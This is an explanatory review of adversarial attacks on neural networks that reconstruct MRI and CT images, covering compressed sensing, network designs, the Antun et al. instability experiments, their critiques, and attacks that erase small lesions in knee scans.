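# Adversarial attacks on neural networks that reconstruct medical images, and hybrid defences against them

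## How scanner measurements become images

Medical image reconstruction computes a picture of the body's interior from a scanner's raw measurements. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) and X-ray computed tomography (CT) both need it because neither machine records a picture directly. For decades engineers used explicit formulas and optimisation. Since the late 2010s, neural networks trained on large collections of earlier scans have done a growing share of the work, and they usually give cleaner pictures from shorter or lower-dose scans. Some of these networks are vulnerable to adversarial attacks, which are very small changes to the measurements that someone has deliberately searched for. Such a change can make a network blur an organ, draw a lesion that the patient does not have, or remove a real one. Hybrid defences combine the trained network with the scanner's known physics and older mathematical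 methods. The best known is ACID (Analytic Compressed Iterative Deep reconstruction).

### One equation for two scanners

Measurements from both machines follow the equation $y = Ax + e$, where $y$ is the list of measurements, $x$ is the unknown image written as a list of pixel values, and $e$ is noise. The matrix $A$, called the forward model, describes the known physics that turns an image into measurements. Reconstruction means recovering $x$ from $y$.

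In CT, each measurement comes from a thin X-ray beam that crosses the body. The detector measures how much the beam has weakened, and taking the logarithm of that number gives the sum of the tissue's attenuation along the beam's path. So each row of $A$ adds up the pixels on one straight line. The scanner repeats this from many angles, and the stacked readings form the sinogram.

In an MRI scanner, magnetic gradients push the signals from different places in the body out of step, so that each reading gives the strength of one spatial frequency, a regular stripe pattern across the image. The grid of all these frequencies is called k-space. Çukur, Dar and colleagues (2025), in *A Tutorial on MRI Reconstruction*, write the MRI measurement operator $A$ as a chain of operations: weight the image by the sensitivity of each receiver coil, take the Fourier transform, and keep only the frequencies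 that the scanner sampled. Engineers know $A$ well but not perfectly. Heckel, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning for accelerated and robust MRI reconstruction*, list patient motion and unevenness in the magnetic field among the exceptions.

If an MRI scanner sampled all of k-space, an inverse Fourier transform would be nearly enough to produce the image. But a standard brain protocol takes 20 to 30 minutes, according to Çukur and colleagues, and a patient who moves can spoil it. To save time, scanners sample only one part in $R$ of k-space, where $R$ is the acceleration factor. Routine protocols use an $R$ of about 2 to 4, and better reconstruction could shorten the brain protocol to 5 or 10 minutes.

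CT exposes the patient to radiation. A hospital can lower the dose by turning down the X-ray tube, which makes $e$ larger, or by taking fewer views, which removes rows from $A$. Berrada (2026), in *Stability and Robustness Analysis of Regularized Reconstruction Methods for Low-Dose Computed Tomography*, simulated a slice of 256 by 256 pixels, or 65,536 unknowns. With 180 views there were 46,080 measurements, and with 60 views only 15,360.

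### What the measurements leave open

If an image has two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a single beam passes through both, the reading is $y = x_1 + x_2$. A reading of 8 could come from (3, 5), (4, 4) or (8, 0). Adding an amount to one pixel and subtracting it from the other doesn't change the reading. Changes that leave every measurement the same make up the null space of $A$, the set of all $z$ with $Az = 0$. Berrada's 60-view scan has a null space of at least 50,176 dimensions, because it has 50,176 more unknowns than measurements. A lesion whose pattern lay wholly inside the null space would not affect the data, so no algorithm could recover it from that data alone.

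Adding another beam that crosses slightly more of the right-hand pixel, so that its reading is $x_1 + 1.01x_2$, removes the null space. Only the image (3, 5) gives readings of 8 and 8.05. But if noise raises 8.05 to 8.10, the only image that fits is (−2, 10). An error of 0.05 in the data has become an error of about 7 in the image, a magnification of roughly 141. An error of the same size that pushes the two readings in opposite directions is magnified about 200 times.

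This is called ill-conditioning. Some large image changes barely alter the measurements, so small measurement errors cause large image errors. The usual measure is the condition number, which Auras, Gandikota and colleagues (2024) define in *Robustness and Exploration of Variational and Machine Learning Approaches to Inverse Problems* as the ratio of $A$'s largest singular value to its smallest. The singular values are the factors by which $A$ stretches or shrinks an image change along its principal directions. The ratio is about 400 for the two-beam scan, compared with an ideal of 1.

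The simplest reconstruction methods do little about either problem. Filtered back-projection, the classical CT formula, boosts the sinogram's high frequencies and then smears each filtered reading back along its beam. In a low-dose scan those frequencies are mostly noise, so the image fills with grain and streaks. The MRI counterpart puts zeros wherever the scanner skipped a frequency, which causes aliasing. Displaced copies of the anatomy overlap or, if the sampling was random, spread out into something that looks like noise.

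### Compressed sensing

Since many images fit the data, some outside assumption has to pick one. The classical way to supply it is to look for the image that minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|Ax - y\|_2^2 + \lambda\, R(x).$$

The squared term is the data misfit, the gap between the recorded measurements and those the candidate image would produce. The regulariser $R(x)$ is large for implausible images, and $\lambda$ sets how much misfit to accept in exchange for a more plausible image.

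Compressed sensing is the version in which "plausible" means sparse. A wavelet transform $\Phi$, for instance, rewrites an image as a list of coefficients, most of them close to zero for ordinary anatomy, and $R(x) = \|\Phi x\|_1$ adds up their absolute values. Another common choice is total variation (TV), which adds up the jumps between neighbouring pixels:

$$\mathrm{TV}(x) = \sum_{i,j}\sqrt{(x_{i,j}-x_{i-1,j})^2 + (x_{i,j}-x_{i,j-1})^2}.$$

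TV adds up the sizes of the jumps without squaring them, so a rise of 10 between two organs adds 10 to the penalty whether it happens in one step or in ten steps of 1. The older Tikhonov method squares the jumps first, so the single step adds 100 and the gradual ramp only 10. Tikhonov therefore favours the ramp and blurs sharp edges. TV keeps the edges, but it tends to turn gentle shading into flat terraces, an artefact called staircasing. In Berrada's comparison, TV gave the best overall compromise between accuracy and stability, and filtered back-projection was highly sensitive to noise and missing views.

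Minimizing TV can also produce a wrong image that fits the data perfectly. Among the images that fit the reading of 8 in the one-beam scan, (4, 4) has the least total variation. If the true image is (3, 5), the reconstruction loses the difference between the pixels, even though its data misfit is zero.

Wavelet-type penalties lead to a simple algorithm that many later networks copy. Starting from a rough image, it repeats two operations:

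$$v_t = x_t - \alpha A^H(Ax_t - y), \qquad x_{t+1} = \Phi^H S_{\alpha\lambda}(\Phi v_t).$$

The left-hand formula predicts the measurements from the current image, subtracts the real ones, maps the difference back to image space with $A^H$ (the conjugate transpose of $A$) and takes a step of size $\alpha$ to reduce the difference. The right-hand formula makes the result sparser by soft thresholding. $S_\tau$ moves every coefficient towards zero by $\tau$ and sets any smaller than $\tau$ in magnitude to zero. With a threshold of 0.5, the coefficients 3, −0.2, 0.4 and −1.5 become 2.5, 0, 0 and −1. This removes the small coefficients, which contain most of the noise and aliasing, and slightly shrinks the large ones.

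In *Robust Uncertainty Principles*, Candes, Romberg and Tao (2004) tested reconstruction with most of the data missing. They sampled the Fourier transform of a standard 512 by 512 pixel test picture, the Logan-Shepp phantom, along 22 radial lines of 512 samples each. That is about 4 percent of the numbers one would expect to need. Filling the gaps with zeros gave severe artefacts, while minimising total variation recovered the phantom exactly. According to *On the role of total variation in compressed sensing* (2014), this experiment motivated much of the following decade's research.

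The phantom is an unusually easy case because it consists of a few flat patches and has no noise. A year later, the same three mathematicians proved a result for noisy data in *Stable Signal Recovery from Incomplete and Inaccurate Measurements* (Candes, Romberg and Tao, 2005). The result applies when the image is sparse, with at most $S$ nonzero entries, and the matrix $A$ nearly preserves the length of every sparse vector. If two images have at most $S$ nonzero entries each, their difference has at most $2S$. When $A$ cannot shrink such a difference to almost nothing, the two images must produce clearly different measurements. The null space is just as large, but it contains no sparse images. Under these conditions, the reconstruction error is at most a constant times the size of the noise. The constant is about 8.8 if $A$ changes the squared length of vectors with up to $4S$ nonzero entries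 by no more than a fifth. An image that is only approximately sparse adds a further error, in proportion to what remains after its $S$ largest entries are removed.

The reconstruction also depends on which frequencies the scanner samples. If it picks them at random, the condition on $A$ holds with overwhelming probability for sufficiently sparse images. An unlucky choice can miss the signal entirely. The 2004 paper gives the example of a signal of 10,000 points that is zero except for 100 evenly spaced spikes. Its Fourier transform is also 100 evenly spaced spikes, so a scanner that sampled only the other 9,900 frequencies would measure zero every time, and the reconstruction would be blank.

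Compressed sensing guarantees stable reconstruction only for images and sampling patterns that meet its conditions, and real anatomy is just roughly sparse. The method is also slow, requires tuning $\lambda$, and tends to leave blocky artefacts at high acceleration.

### Three families of network

A trained network replaces the hand-written penalty with patterns learned from previous scans. Engineers usually collect pairs of undersampled measurements and good images, then adjust the network's weights until its outputs are close to the good images. The two-pixel example shows the effect on the null space. If the right-hand pixel was brighter than the left by 2 in most training patients, the network will turn a reading of 8 into (3, 5), even for the rare patient whose true values are (5, 3). Çukur and colleagues use "hallucination" for two kinds of false detail: leakage, where features common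 among the training subjects appear in a patient who lacks them, and loss, where true features vanish.

The most radical design is direct mapping, in which a network turns raw measurements into an image and must also learn the physics from examples. AUTOMAP, the standard example, passes k-space data through fully connected layers, in which every input feeds every output, and then through convolutional layers, which apply small local filters. A fully connected layer linking 65,536 inputs to as many outputs has about 4.3 billion weights, which partly explains why AUTOMAP's images were small.

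A clean-up network takes a rough image, computed from the measurements by a fixed formula, and removes the streaks or aliasing that fill it. FBPConvNet does this for CT, starting from filtered back-projection. Many such networks use the U-Net design, which shrinks the image in stages to gather context and then enlarges it again, with shortcuts that carry fine detail across. DAGAN, for MRI, trains its clean-up network against another network trained to tell reconstructed images from real ones. This "adversarial" training is unrelated to adversarial attacks. In a basic clean-up network, physics enters only through the rough first image, and nothing afterwards checks that the final image still agrees with the measurements.

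Unrolled networks do make that check, several times over. They copy the compressed-sensing loop above for a fixed number of rounds, keep its physics step, and put a trained network where the soft thresholding was. In the variational network one round is

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta_t A^H(Ax_t - y) + \mathrm{CNN}_t(x_t),$$

where the step size $\eta_t$ and the convolutional network $\mathrm{CNN}_t$ both come from training. MoDL (model-based deep learning) enforces the data more firmly. Its network produces a denoised image $z$, a solver then finds the $x$ that minimises $\|Ax - y\|_2^2 + \lambda\|x - z\|_2^2$, and the same network weights serve in every round. Heckel and colleagues counted unrolled designs among the best performers in 2024, at the price of a lot of memory during training. They resemble classical algorithms less than the formulas suggest, though. A classical algorithm settles down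 if it runs for longer, whereas an unrolled network that runs for more rounds than it had in training typically produces severe artefacts, as Auras and colleagues note.

*On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction* (Antun, Renna and colleagues, 2019) tests the stability of networks from all three families. These networks give an idea of how little data such methods work from.

| Network | Family | Scan | Data measured |
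|---|---|---|---|
| AUTOMAP | direct mapping | brain MRI, one coil, low resolution | 60% of k-space |
| DAGAN | clean-up | brain MRI, one coil | 20% of k-space |
| FBPConvNet (versions Ell 50 and Med 50) | clean-up | CT | 50 views |
| Deep MRI | unrolled | heart MRI, one coil | 33% of k-space |
| MRI-VN (a variational network) | unrolled | knee MRI, 15 coils | 15% of k-space |

Newer methods built on diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into realistic images step by step, do not belong to these families. In 2025, Çukur and colleagues described such generative methods as mainly in the basic research stage and prone to hallucination.

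GE HealthCare's TrueFidelity became the first commercial deep-learning reconstruction for CT in 2019, according to *A review of image processing and analysis of computed tomography images*. Products of this kind often ship with their weights frozen, so they do not keep learning in the hospital. Friebe (2025), in *AI in radiology and interventions*, calls deep learning standard in MRI and CT reconstruction and expects it to be nearly universal by 2030. *Recent trends in scientific research in chest radiology* lists Canon's AiCE and GE's AIR Recon DL for MRI as post-processing, which is roughly the clean-up family, and Philips's SmartSpeed AI and Siemens's Deep Resolve Boost as physics-driven. In a small comparison at one hospital, with 26 patients and 113 pairs of sequences, *Deep learning MRI halves scan time and preserves image quality* reported that Siemens's Deep Resolve did both.

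### Scores, stability and the adversarial perturbation

Most papers grade a reconstruction by comparing it with a reference image made from complete data. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) uses the mean squared pixel error, MSE, and the largest possible pixel value, $M$:

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{M^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}.$$

The unit is the decibel, and higher is better. The structural similarity index (SSIM) instead compares small windows of the two images, $a$ and $b$, by their average brightness $\mu$, their variance $\sigma^2$ and their covariance $\sigma_{ab}$:

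$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + c_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + c_2)}{(\mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2 + c_1)(\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + c_2)}.$$

The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero. The score is the average over all windows, and identical images get 1.

Neither score is a good guide to diagnosis. Suppose a reconstruction of 256 by 256 pixels is perfect except that it has erased a lesion of 5 by 5 pixels, which differed from its surroundings by a fifth of the brightness range. Its PSNR is about 48 decibels. A reconstruction that keeps the lesion but adds 1 percent noise everywhere scores lower, at 40 decibels. Çukur and colleagues also urge caution with both scores and want evidence that a method supports correct diagnosis.

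Stability needs a measure of its own. A reconstruction method $G$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ if $L$ is the smallest number for which

$$\|G(y + \delta) - G(y)\|_2 \le L\,\|\delta\|_2$$

holds for all measurements $y$ and all changes $\delta$. It is the worst magnification the method can produce. Exact inversion of the two-beam scan has an $L$ of about 200. A small $L$ is no virtue by itself: a program that printed the same average patient every time would have an $L$ of zero. As Auras and colleagues point out, a method with a small fixed $L$ cannot accurately invert an ill-conditioned scan, and a later theorem ties instability to the null space as well. For neural networks there is also a practical obstacle, because computing $L$ exactly is intractable in general even with two layers. Researchers make do with upper bounds, or they look for bad cases.

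An adversarial perturbation is such a bad case. For a size limit $\epsilon$, Auras and colleagues define it as

$$\delta_{\mathrm{adv}} = \arg\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \|G(y+\delta) - G(y)\|_2,$$

the change within the limit that moves the reconstruction furthest. An attacker with a particular false detail in mind can replace the distance with a measure of how close the output comes to the desired picture. Nobody solves this problem exactly. Attackers follow the gradient uphill in small steps and trim the perturbation whenever it exceeds $\epsilon$, so a successful attack proves that a method is at least that unstable, while a failed one proves rather little. Random noise is a much weaker test. It spreads over thousands of directions and puts hardly any of its energy into the worst one.

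The attacker may also start from the image. Antun and colleagues look for a small image change $r$ that makes the network's output on the altered measurements $y + Ar$ differ greatly from its output on $y$. A slightly different body would have produced these altered measurements.

Attacks on reconstruction resemble the better-known attacks on image classifiers, in which an invisible change to a photograph of a cat turns the label into "fire truck". A classifier chooses among separate labels, so its output must be discontinuous, and an attack only has to push an image across the boundary between two labels. A reconstruction method, however, produces a whole image, with no such boundary to cross, so the damage can be slight or total and can be confined to one corner of an otherwise excellent picture. Its output need not be discontinuous either. For Fourier measurements, as Antun and colleagues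 stress, there are accurate methods whose output depends continuously on the data, and compressed sensing under the conditions above is one of them.

Success is also harder to judge when an attack targets a reconstruction rather than an image classifier. If a classifier gives an altered photograph of a cat a new label, the label is wrong because the photograph still shows a cat. But altered scanner data may be the true data of a patient with slightly different anatomy, and an accurate method should then reconstruct that anatomy. Antun and colleagues therefore ran a compressed-sensing method on the same altered data to check that the damage came from the network and not from the ill-conditioning of the scan.

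## The first attacks on reconstruction networks

In limited-angle CT, the X-ray source cannot travel all the way round the patient, for instance because another part of the machine is in the way. The scan has no data from some directions, so filtered back-projection produces distorted outlines and heavy streaks. Clean-up networks repair such images well. In 2018, *Some Investigations on Robustness of Deep Learning in Limited Angle Tomography*, by Huang, Würfl and colleagues, tested whether a small disturbance could make one of these networks miss a lesion.

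They trained a U-Net on simulated 120-degree scans of 221 noise-free slices from 17 patients, and added an artificial lesion of 3 mm radius to another patient's scan. On clean data, the network restored the body's outline and showed the lesion clearly, but it also produced a cavity that was not there. When they simulated ordinary photon noise in the measurements, the lesion almost disappeared and the skin shifted by up to 1 cm in the reconstruction, which looked free of artefacts. Retraining the network on noisy scans restored the lesion, though slightly smoothed.

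Retraining did not help against a deliberate attack. Huang and colleagues searched for a small change to the network's input image that would bring the output close to a reconstruction without the lesion. They penalised changes near the lesion much more heavily than others, to keep the search from simply removing the lesion from the input. After 32 steps the lesion was still visible in the altered input but missing from the output of both the original and the retrained network. A U-Net computes each pixel from a wide area of the input, so changes far from the lesion could erase it from the output.

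Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020), in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, credit Huang and colleagues with the first effort to apply adversarial attacks to reconstruction, but raise two objections. First, no method can stably recover certain parts of the image in limited-angle CT, so a failure there may not be caused by the network. Second, the perturbation altered the rough image after back-projection and does not correspond to noise in the measurements. The evidence was also limited to one slice of one patient, and Huang and colleagues themselves thought such perturbations unlikely to occur in a clinic.

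### How the attack works

A much broader study, *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction and the potential costs of AI* (Antun, Renna and colleagues, 2020), followed as a preprint in 2019 and appeared in the journal PNAS a year later. Antun and colleagues tested six existing networks and attacked the whole path from measurements to image. Researchers use such attacks to find out how bad the worst case is. *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing* (2021) points out that nobody is normally trying to sabotage a scan.

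Attacks on classifiers often look for the smallest change that alters the label. The nearest equivalent here would be the smallest image change $r$ that moves the output by at least some set amount, but there may be no $r$ that moves it so far. Another option is to fix the size of $r$ and maximise the damage. Antun and colleagues instead put a price on size:

$$\max_r\; Q(r), \qquad Q(r) = \tfrac{1}{2}\|f(y + Ar) - p(x)\|_2^2 - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|r\|_2^2.$$

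Here $f$ is the network, $x$ the original image and $y = Ax$ its measurements. The first term grows as the output moves away from a reference image $p(x)$, the second penalizes the size of $r$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The reference can be the true image $x$ or the network's own undisturbed output $f(y)$. With the second choice, the attack searches for a small $r$ that makes the distance between $f(y + Ar)$ and $f(y)$ large. The attack is untargeted, meaning that any large change counts, regardless of its location or appearance.

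The search starts from faint random noise. Every pixel of $r_0$ is a random number between 0 and 1, multiplied by a small factor $\tau$. When $p(x) = f(y)$, the search needs this noise to get going: at $r = 0$ the two pictures in the first term coincide, the gradient is exactly zero, and nothing would ever move. Each round then computes the gradient of $Q$,

$$\nabla Q(r) = A^H \nabla g(y + Ar) - \lambda r, \qquad g(u) = \tfrac{1}{2}\|f(u) - p(x)\|_2^2.$$

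Backpropagation, normally used to adjust a network's weights, computes $\nabla g$, the direction in which a small change to the data does the most damage. $A^H$ maps that direction to an image, and the term $-\lambda r$ pulls the perturbation $r$ back towards zero. Any part of $r$ in the null space leaves the data unchanged, so it adds nothing to the damage and gradually shrinks.

The round ends with a step:

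$$v_{i+1} = \gamma v_i + \eta \nabla Q(r_i), \qquad r_{i+1} = r_i + v_{i+1}.$$

This is gradient ascent with momentum. The learning rate $\eta$ scales the new gradient, and $\gamma$ sets how much of the previous step is kept. All the attacks that Antun and colleagues list used $\gamma = 0.9$. With this value, if the gradient keeps pointing the same way, the steps grow to $1/(1 - 0.9) = 10$ times the length they would have without momentum. Gradients that keep reversing largely cancel.

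The algorithm has no stopping rule and no cap on the size of $r$. The user picks the number of rounds, and Antun and colleagues used 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 to make three perturbations of growing size for Deep MRI. Against AUTOMAP, one series of perturbations took only 12 to 24 rounds. They chose the other settings by trial, with $\lambda$ ranging from 0.001 for Deep MRI to 20 for Med-50. The attacks on different networks therefore differ in strength, so the results can't be used to rank the networks. Genzel and colleagues prefer a fixed limit on the size of $r$ because it controls the noise level exactly.

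Two details show how much such a search depends on its settings. For CT, suitable values of $\gamma$ and $\eta$ were hard to find until Antun and colleagues replaced $A^H$ with filtered back-projection. The search then no longer follows the true gradient of $Q$. That does not invalidate the perturbations it finds, since all that matters is what the network does with them. And for AUTOMAP they tried both choices of $p(x)$, which produced artefacts of clearly different quality. (A caption and a table in the preprint disagree about which choice produced which picture.)

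### Changing the image or changing the data

The perturbation $r$ is an image, and the network receives it only as $Ar$. Antun and colleagues deliberately perturbed the image because anyone can see that $x$ and $x + r$ look alike and conclude that their reconstructions should too. Changes to the image also have natural causes, such as a slight movement or a small difference in anatomy, whereas noise and faulty equipment act directly on the measurements.

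Raj, Bresler and Li (2020), in *Improving Robustness of Deep-Learning-Based Image Reconstruction*, argue that an attack should change the measurements rather than the image. Their main reason is ill-conditioning, which the two-beam scan from the previous section illustrates. Exact inversion turns $A(x + r)$ back into $x + r$, so a change to the image comes out the same size and the method looks perfectly stable. But the same method can magnify a change made directly to the two readings by a factor of about 200. Raj and colleagues add that some changes to the measurements may match no change to the image, and that small errors in the forward model $A$ can produce such changes.

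This hardly matters for single-coil MRI but can matter for multi-coil MRI and CT. In single-coil MRI with a normalised Fourier transform, $AA^H$ is the identity, so any data change $e$ equals $Ar$ for the image change $r = A^H e$, which has the same size as $e$. Since $Ar$ is never larger than $r$, equal limits on the image change and the data change allow exactly the same altered data, provided that $r$ may be complex-valued, as MRI images are. The 15-coil knee scan, however, records $15 \times 0.15 = 2.25$ numbers per pixel at 15 percent sampling, so many changes to its data match no image. In CT, some image patterns barely register in the sinogram, so an attacker who works in the image needs a large $r$ to change the data even slightly in those directions. Antun and colleagues may therefore have missed some failures in CT and multi-coil MRI, but this objection gives no reason to doubt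 the failures they found.

### Artefacts from changes too small to see

Antun and colleagues made a series of three perturbations against Deep MRI, the unrolled network for heart scans. All three were almost invisible when added to the image, but the reconstructions went from very good to almost unrecognisable. A doctor would have thrown out the last reconstruction. The first is more worrying, because its perturbation was completely invisible and the artefact it caused was hard to dismiss as unphysical.

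As a safeguard, Deep MRI's final layer puts the measured frequencies back into the image unchanged, according to the supplement to Antun and colleagues' preprint. The damaged reconstruction therefore agrees perfectly with the altered data despite its artefacts, so comparing the two would reveal nothing wrong. Nearly all of the damage must lie in the two thirds of k-space that the scanner skipped. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Low dose CT Recovery* (2024) reports that attacks on unrolled CT networks also degrade the images while leaving them in fairly good agreement with the data.

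AUTOMAP failed differently, in that both the perturbations and the damage they caused looked like white noise. Antun and colleagues had drawn a small heart into the brain image, and it faded from the reconstruction as the perturbation grew, until it disappeared. Noise is common in MRI, so a radiologist would have had little reason to suspect that a detail was missing.

They ran the search to convergence on the variational network MRI-VN and on Med-50, the version of FBPConvNet trained on medical images. A barely visible change caused substantial, misleading artefacts in MRI-VN's output. They rated Med-50 only moderately unstable, though it too produced severe artefacts. Moderate instability is a fairly good result for a CT network, because inverting a CT scan is inherently less stable than inverting a Fourier transform.

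In their preprint, Antun and colleagues left open whether these artefacts were rare. For the journal version, they added an experiment on whether such a perturbation could arise by accident. They took the smallest Deep MRI perturbation, added random noise a quarter of its size, and saw the same artefact. They concluded that a region of harmful perturbations surrounds the one they had found, so the chance of hitting one is above zero and such failures are "not necessarily rare events". The experiment is weaker evidence than that phrase suggests, because it began at a point that took 2,000 rounds of directed search to reach and does not show how often ordinary noise or patient movement would land nearby. The probability could be above zero and still be negligible. Antun and colleagues accept that estimating it may be very hard, because real disturbances mix generic noise with highly specific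 causes such as movement or a malfunction.

### Lost details and surplus data

Their second test involved no search. They drew playing-card symbols and the words "CAN U SEE IT" into an image, computed the measurements of the altered image, and checked whether the additions survived reconstruction. They used the symbols as stand-ins for a small tumour, reasoning that a network that loses the symbols will probably lose other details of the same size.

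Ell-50, the version of FBPConvNet trained only on synthetic ellipses, unsurprisingly lost every symbol and letter. DAGAN blurred the additions badly. MRI-VN blurred them moderately, in line with its general weakness on fine detail. Deep MRI kept them all, even though none had appeared in its training set and the test used 25 percent of k-space instead of the 33 percent used in training. Before the attack began, AUTOMAP reconstructed the heart without difficulty. Physics World's *AI-reconstructed medical images can't be trusted* (2020) reported that only one of the six networks could reconstruct such details, but the paper itself names two.

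The third test checks whether more data gives a better image, as it does with classical methods. Hospitals would expect this, since some scanners, such as Philips models with compressed sensing, let the operator change the amount of undersampling for every scan. Five of the networks can accept different amounts of data because a fixed formula first turns whatever the scanner recorded into a rough image. AUTOMAP can't accept a different amount because its first layer has one input for each of the 19,710 numbers it was built to receive.

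Antun and colleagues used PSNR on 10 to 30 images per network to measure how reconstruction quality changed with more scan data. Only Deep MRI improved. MRI-VN levelled off, and DAGAN, Med-50 and Ell-50 got worse, with Ell-50 declining most steeply. Ell-50 was trained on scans with 50 views and tested on scans with about 33 to 500.

The networks' designs may explain these results. Ell-50 and Med-50 compute a correction to the back-projected image, which they learned from the streaks left by 50 views. With 200 views there are fewer streaks, so the learned correction probably makes the image worse. Deep MRI copies every measured frequency into its final image, so each extra measurement replaces an estimated value with a measured one.

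Antun and colleagues conclude that engineers would have to retrain a network for every sampling pattern, rate and image size, which could mean hundreds of networks. This is a real burden, but it is less dangerous than the other two problems because an operator can always discard the surplus data and give the network the amount it was trained on. The extra scan time would then be wasted, but the image would be no worse.

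| Network | Tiny perturbation | Inserted details | More data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUTOMAP | noise hides a real detail | kept | cannot use it |
| DAGAN | no result in the main text | badly blurred | worse |
| Deep MRI | severe artefacts | kept | better |
| Ell-50 | no result in the main text | lost | much worse |
| Med-50 | severe artefacts, though less unstable | no result in the main text | worse |
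| MRI-VN | substantial artefacts | moderately blurred | no better |

Antun and colleagues found that networks highly stable in one of the first two tests tended to be highly unstable in the other. Deep MRI, the clearest case, had the best results with inserted details and with extra data, but failed badly under tiny perturbations. A developer who tested it only with inserted lesions would have declared it safe. AUTOMAP showed the same combination. This makes some sense, because a network that reproduces a small detail it has never seen must respond strongly to small changes in the data, and an attacker can exploit that response.

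Antun and colleagues, however, show no network that resisted tiny perturbations but failed on details. Ell-50 and DAGAN are the obvious candidates because they failed on details, but the study includes no perturbation results for either. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2020) ran the missing attacks in *Stabilizing Deep Tomographic Reconstruction*, the paper that introduced ACID. They used the same method on the original Ell-50 and on a DAGAN that they had retrained for 10 percent sampling instead of 20. Both networks failed, so doing badly on details had not protected them from tiny perturbations. Ell-50 distorted edges and lost a line of inserted text, and DAGAN gave the worst MRI reconstructions in the comparison.

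Wu and colleagues also reproduced several of the original results. Ell-50 and DAGAN again lost inserted details and got worse with more data, while AUTOMAP kept the details but failed under attack. The failures are therefore unlikely to have come from a mistake in one team's code.

### Weak points in the design

Some of the six networks differed slightly from the published versions. The AUTOMAP team had not stored the network's weights and had to retrain it, with small differences in the architecture. Antun and colleagues trained DAGAN themselves from the published instructions. They also trained MRI-VN, using 15 percent of k-space, which made the task harder than in the original versions, which used 25 and 33 percent. The sparser sampling may explain some of MRI-VN's trouble with fine detail.

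Several of the training sets were tiny by current standards. Deep MRI was trained on heart scans from five people, and MRI-VN on 200 knee images. More data might have helped, but probably not enough, because AUTOMAP was trained on 50,000 images and also failed. In the preprint, Antun and colleagues conceded that they had tested too few networks to conclude that instability arises regardless of architecture. This caveat does not appear in the journal version's conclusions, which state that deep learning "typically yields unstable methods".

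Genzel and colleagues identify training on noiseless measurements as another source of instability, and they point out that the networks seem to have been trained this way. This criticism does not apply to AUTOMAP, which Antun and colleagues say was trained on brain images with white noise added to the Fourier samples. Huang and colleagues' U-Net also remained vulnerable to attack even after training with noise.

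In the first test, the figures show a single image for each network, after the attack was tuned by hand, and the reader judges the damage by eye. This proves that failures exist, but it cannot show how common they are or how quickly the error grows with the perturbation. Genzel and colleagues argue that measuring this growth is especially important for reconstruction, since the guarantees for compressed sensing are error bounds proportional to the noise.

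The most serious weakness is the comparison with compressed sensing. For CT and single-coil MRI, the benchmark combined a form of total variation with sparsity in shearlets, a relative of wavelets that represents edges well. For the 15-coil scans, it used ordinary wavelets. Antun and colleagues released their code and most of the data. Their shearlet software came from J. Ma and M. März, and März later wrote the critique with Genzel.

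According to the captions in the journal version, the algorithm searched for perturbations that would damage the output of Deep MRI, AUTOMAP, MRI-VN or Med-50, and the benchmark then reconstructed an image from the same altered data. The benchmark reconstructed the image well every time, so the failures came from the networks rather than the scan.

But nobody had searched for a perturbation that would damage the benchmark. A perturbation tuned to one method's weak points may harm another method no more than random noise of the same size. The comparison therefore can't establish that the instabilities are "exclusive only to neural networks based on deep learning", although Antun and colleagues write that it verifies this. Genzel and colleagues call an attack on a classical method crucial for a fair assessment. When they attacked total variation, they found networks at least as robust in every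 setting they tried.

Three members of the original team have since softened the claim in *The troublesome kernel* (Gottschling, Antun and colleagues, 2020), accepting that methods based on sparsity may suffer from some of the same problems, though arguably less dramatically. In February 2026, *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* described the literature as leaning towards the view that classical methods, unlike networks, are stable, but found no consensus.

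## Attacks that add or hide a chosen detail

Antun and colleagues counted any large change to the image as a successful attack, wherever it appeared. A radiologist reading a knee scan looks mainly at a few small structures, and a network can reconstruct the image well overall while losing one of them. This had already happened without any attack in the 2019 fastMRI challenge, a contest built on a public collection of raw MRI scans. The best networks failed to reproduce some torn menisci (the knee's cartilage pads) and small bone spurs, according to Calivá, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robust Training of Deep Learning MRI Reconstruction Models*. In the next round, several of the radiologists judging the images said that none of those made at eightfold acceleration would be acceptable in a clinic.

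Attackers therefore began to choose where the damage should fall, and later what it should look like.

### Small features that a network erases

A small abnormality may vanish because undersampling destroyed the information, or because the network fails to reconstruct a weakened trace that survives in the data, since such features were rare in training. To find out which, *Addressing The False Negative Problem of Deep Learning MRI Reconstruction Models* (Cheng, Calivá and colleagues, 2020) inserted artificial features and searched for those that a network would fail to reconstruct.

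Each test feature $r$ was a blob of 10 connected pixels, visible to the eye, near the centre of a knee image $x$. The attack looks for the blob that the network $f$ reproduces worst:

$$\max_{r \in S}\; \frac{\|T \odot (f(U(x+r)) - (x+r))\|_2^2}{\|T \odot (x+r)\|_2^2}.$$

$S$ is the set of allowed blobs. $U$ takes the Fourier transform, deletes the frequencies the scanner would skip and transforms back. $T$ is a mask that keeps only the blob and everything within 5 pixels of its border, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, so errors elsewhere in the image don't count. The blob is part of the image before the simulated scan, so a correct reconstruction has to show it. This makes success much easier to judge than in an attack whose perturbation is supposed to be invisible.

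For every slice, the team tried 11 random shapes at random positions and kept the one that produced the largest error. Moving the blob step by step in the direction that increased the error was less effective. In an extended study by largely the same team, Calivá and colleagues counted a blob as lost when the error described above exceeded 0.25. They deliberately set this threshold high, so the true loss rates are probably higher. They attacked a U-Net and I-RIM, an iterative network that had won the contest's single-coil knee track, and then retrained both networks on such blobs.

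| Network and acceleration | Slices with a lost blob | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| U-Net, 4× | 88.9% | 3.4% |
| U-Net, 8× | 93.0% | 13.4% |
| I-RIM, 4× | 10.6% | 0.01% |
| I-RIM, 8× | 91.0% | 2.9% |

The rates in the middle column are for the worst of 11 tries. If the tries were independent, the U-Net at 4× would lose about 18 percent of random blobs and I-RIM about 1 percent. At 8× both would lose about a fifth, which is a high rate for features that nobody had tuned closely to the network.

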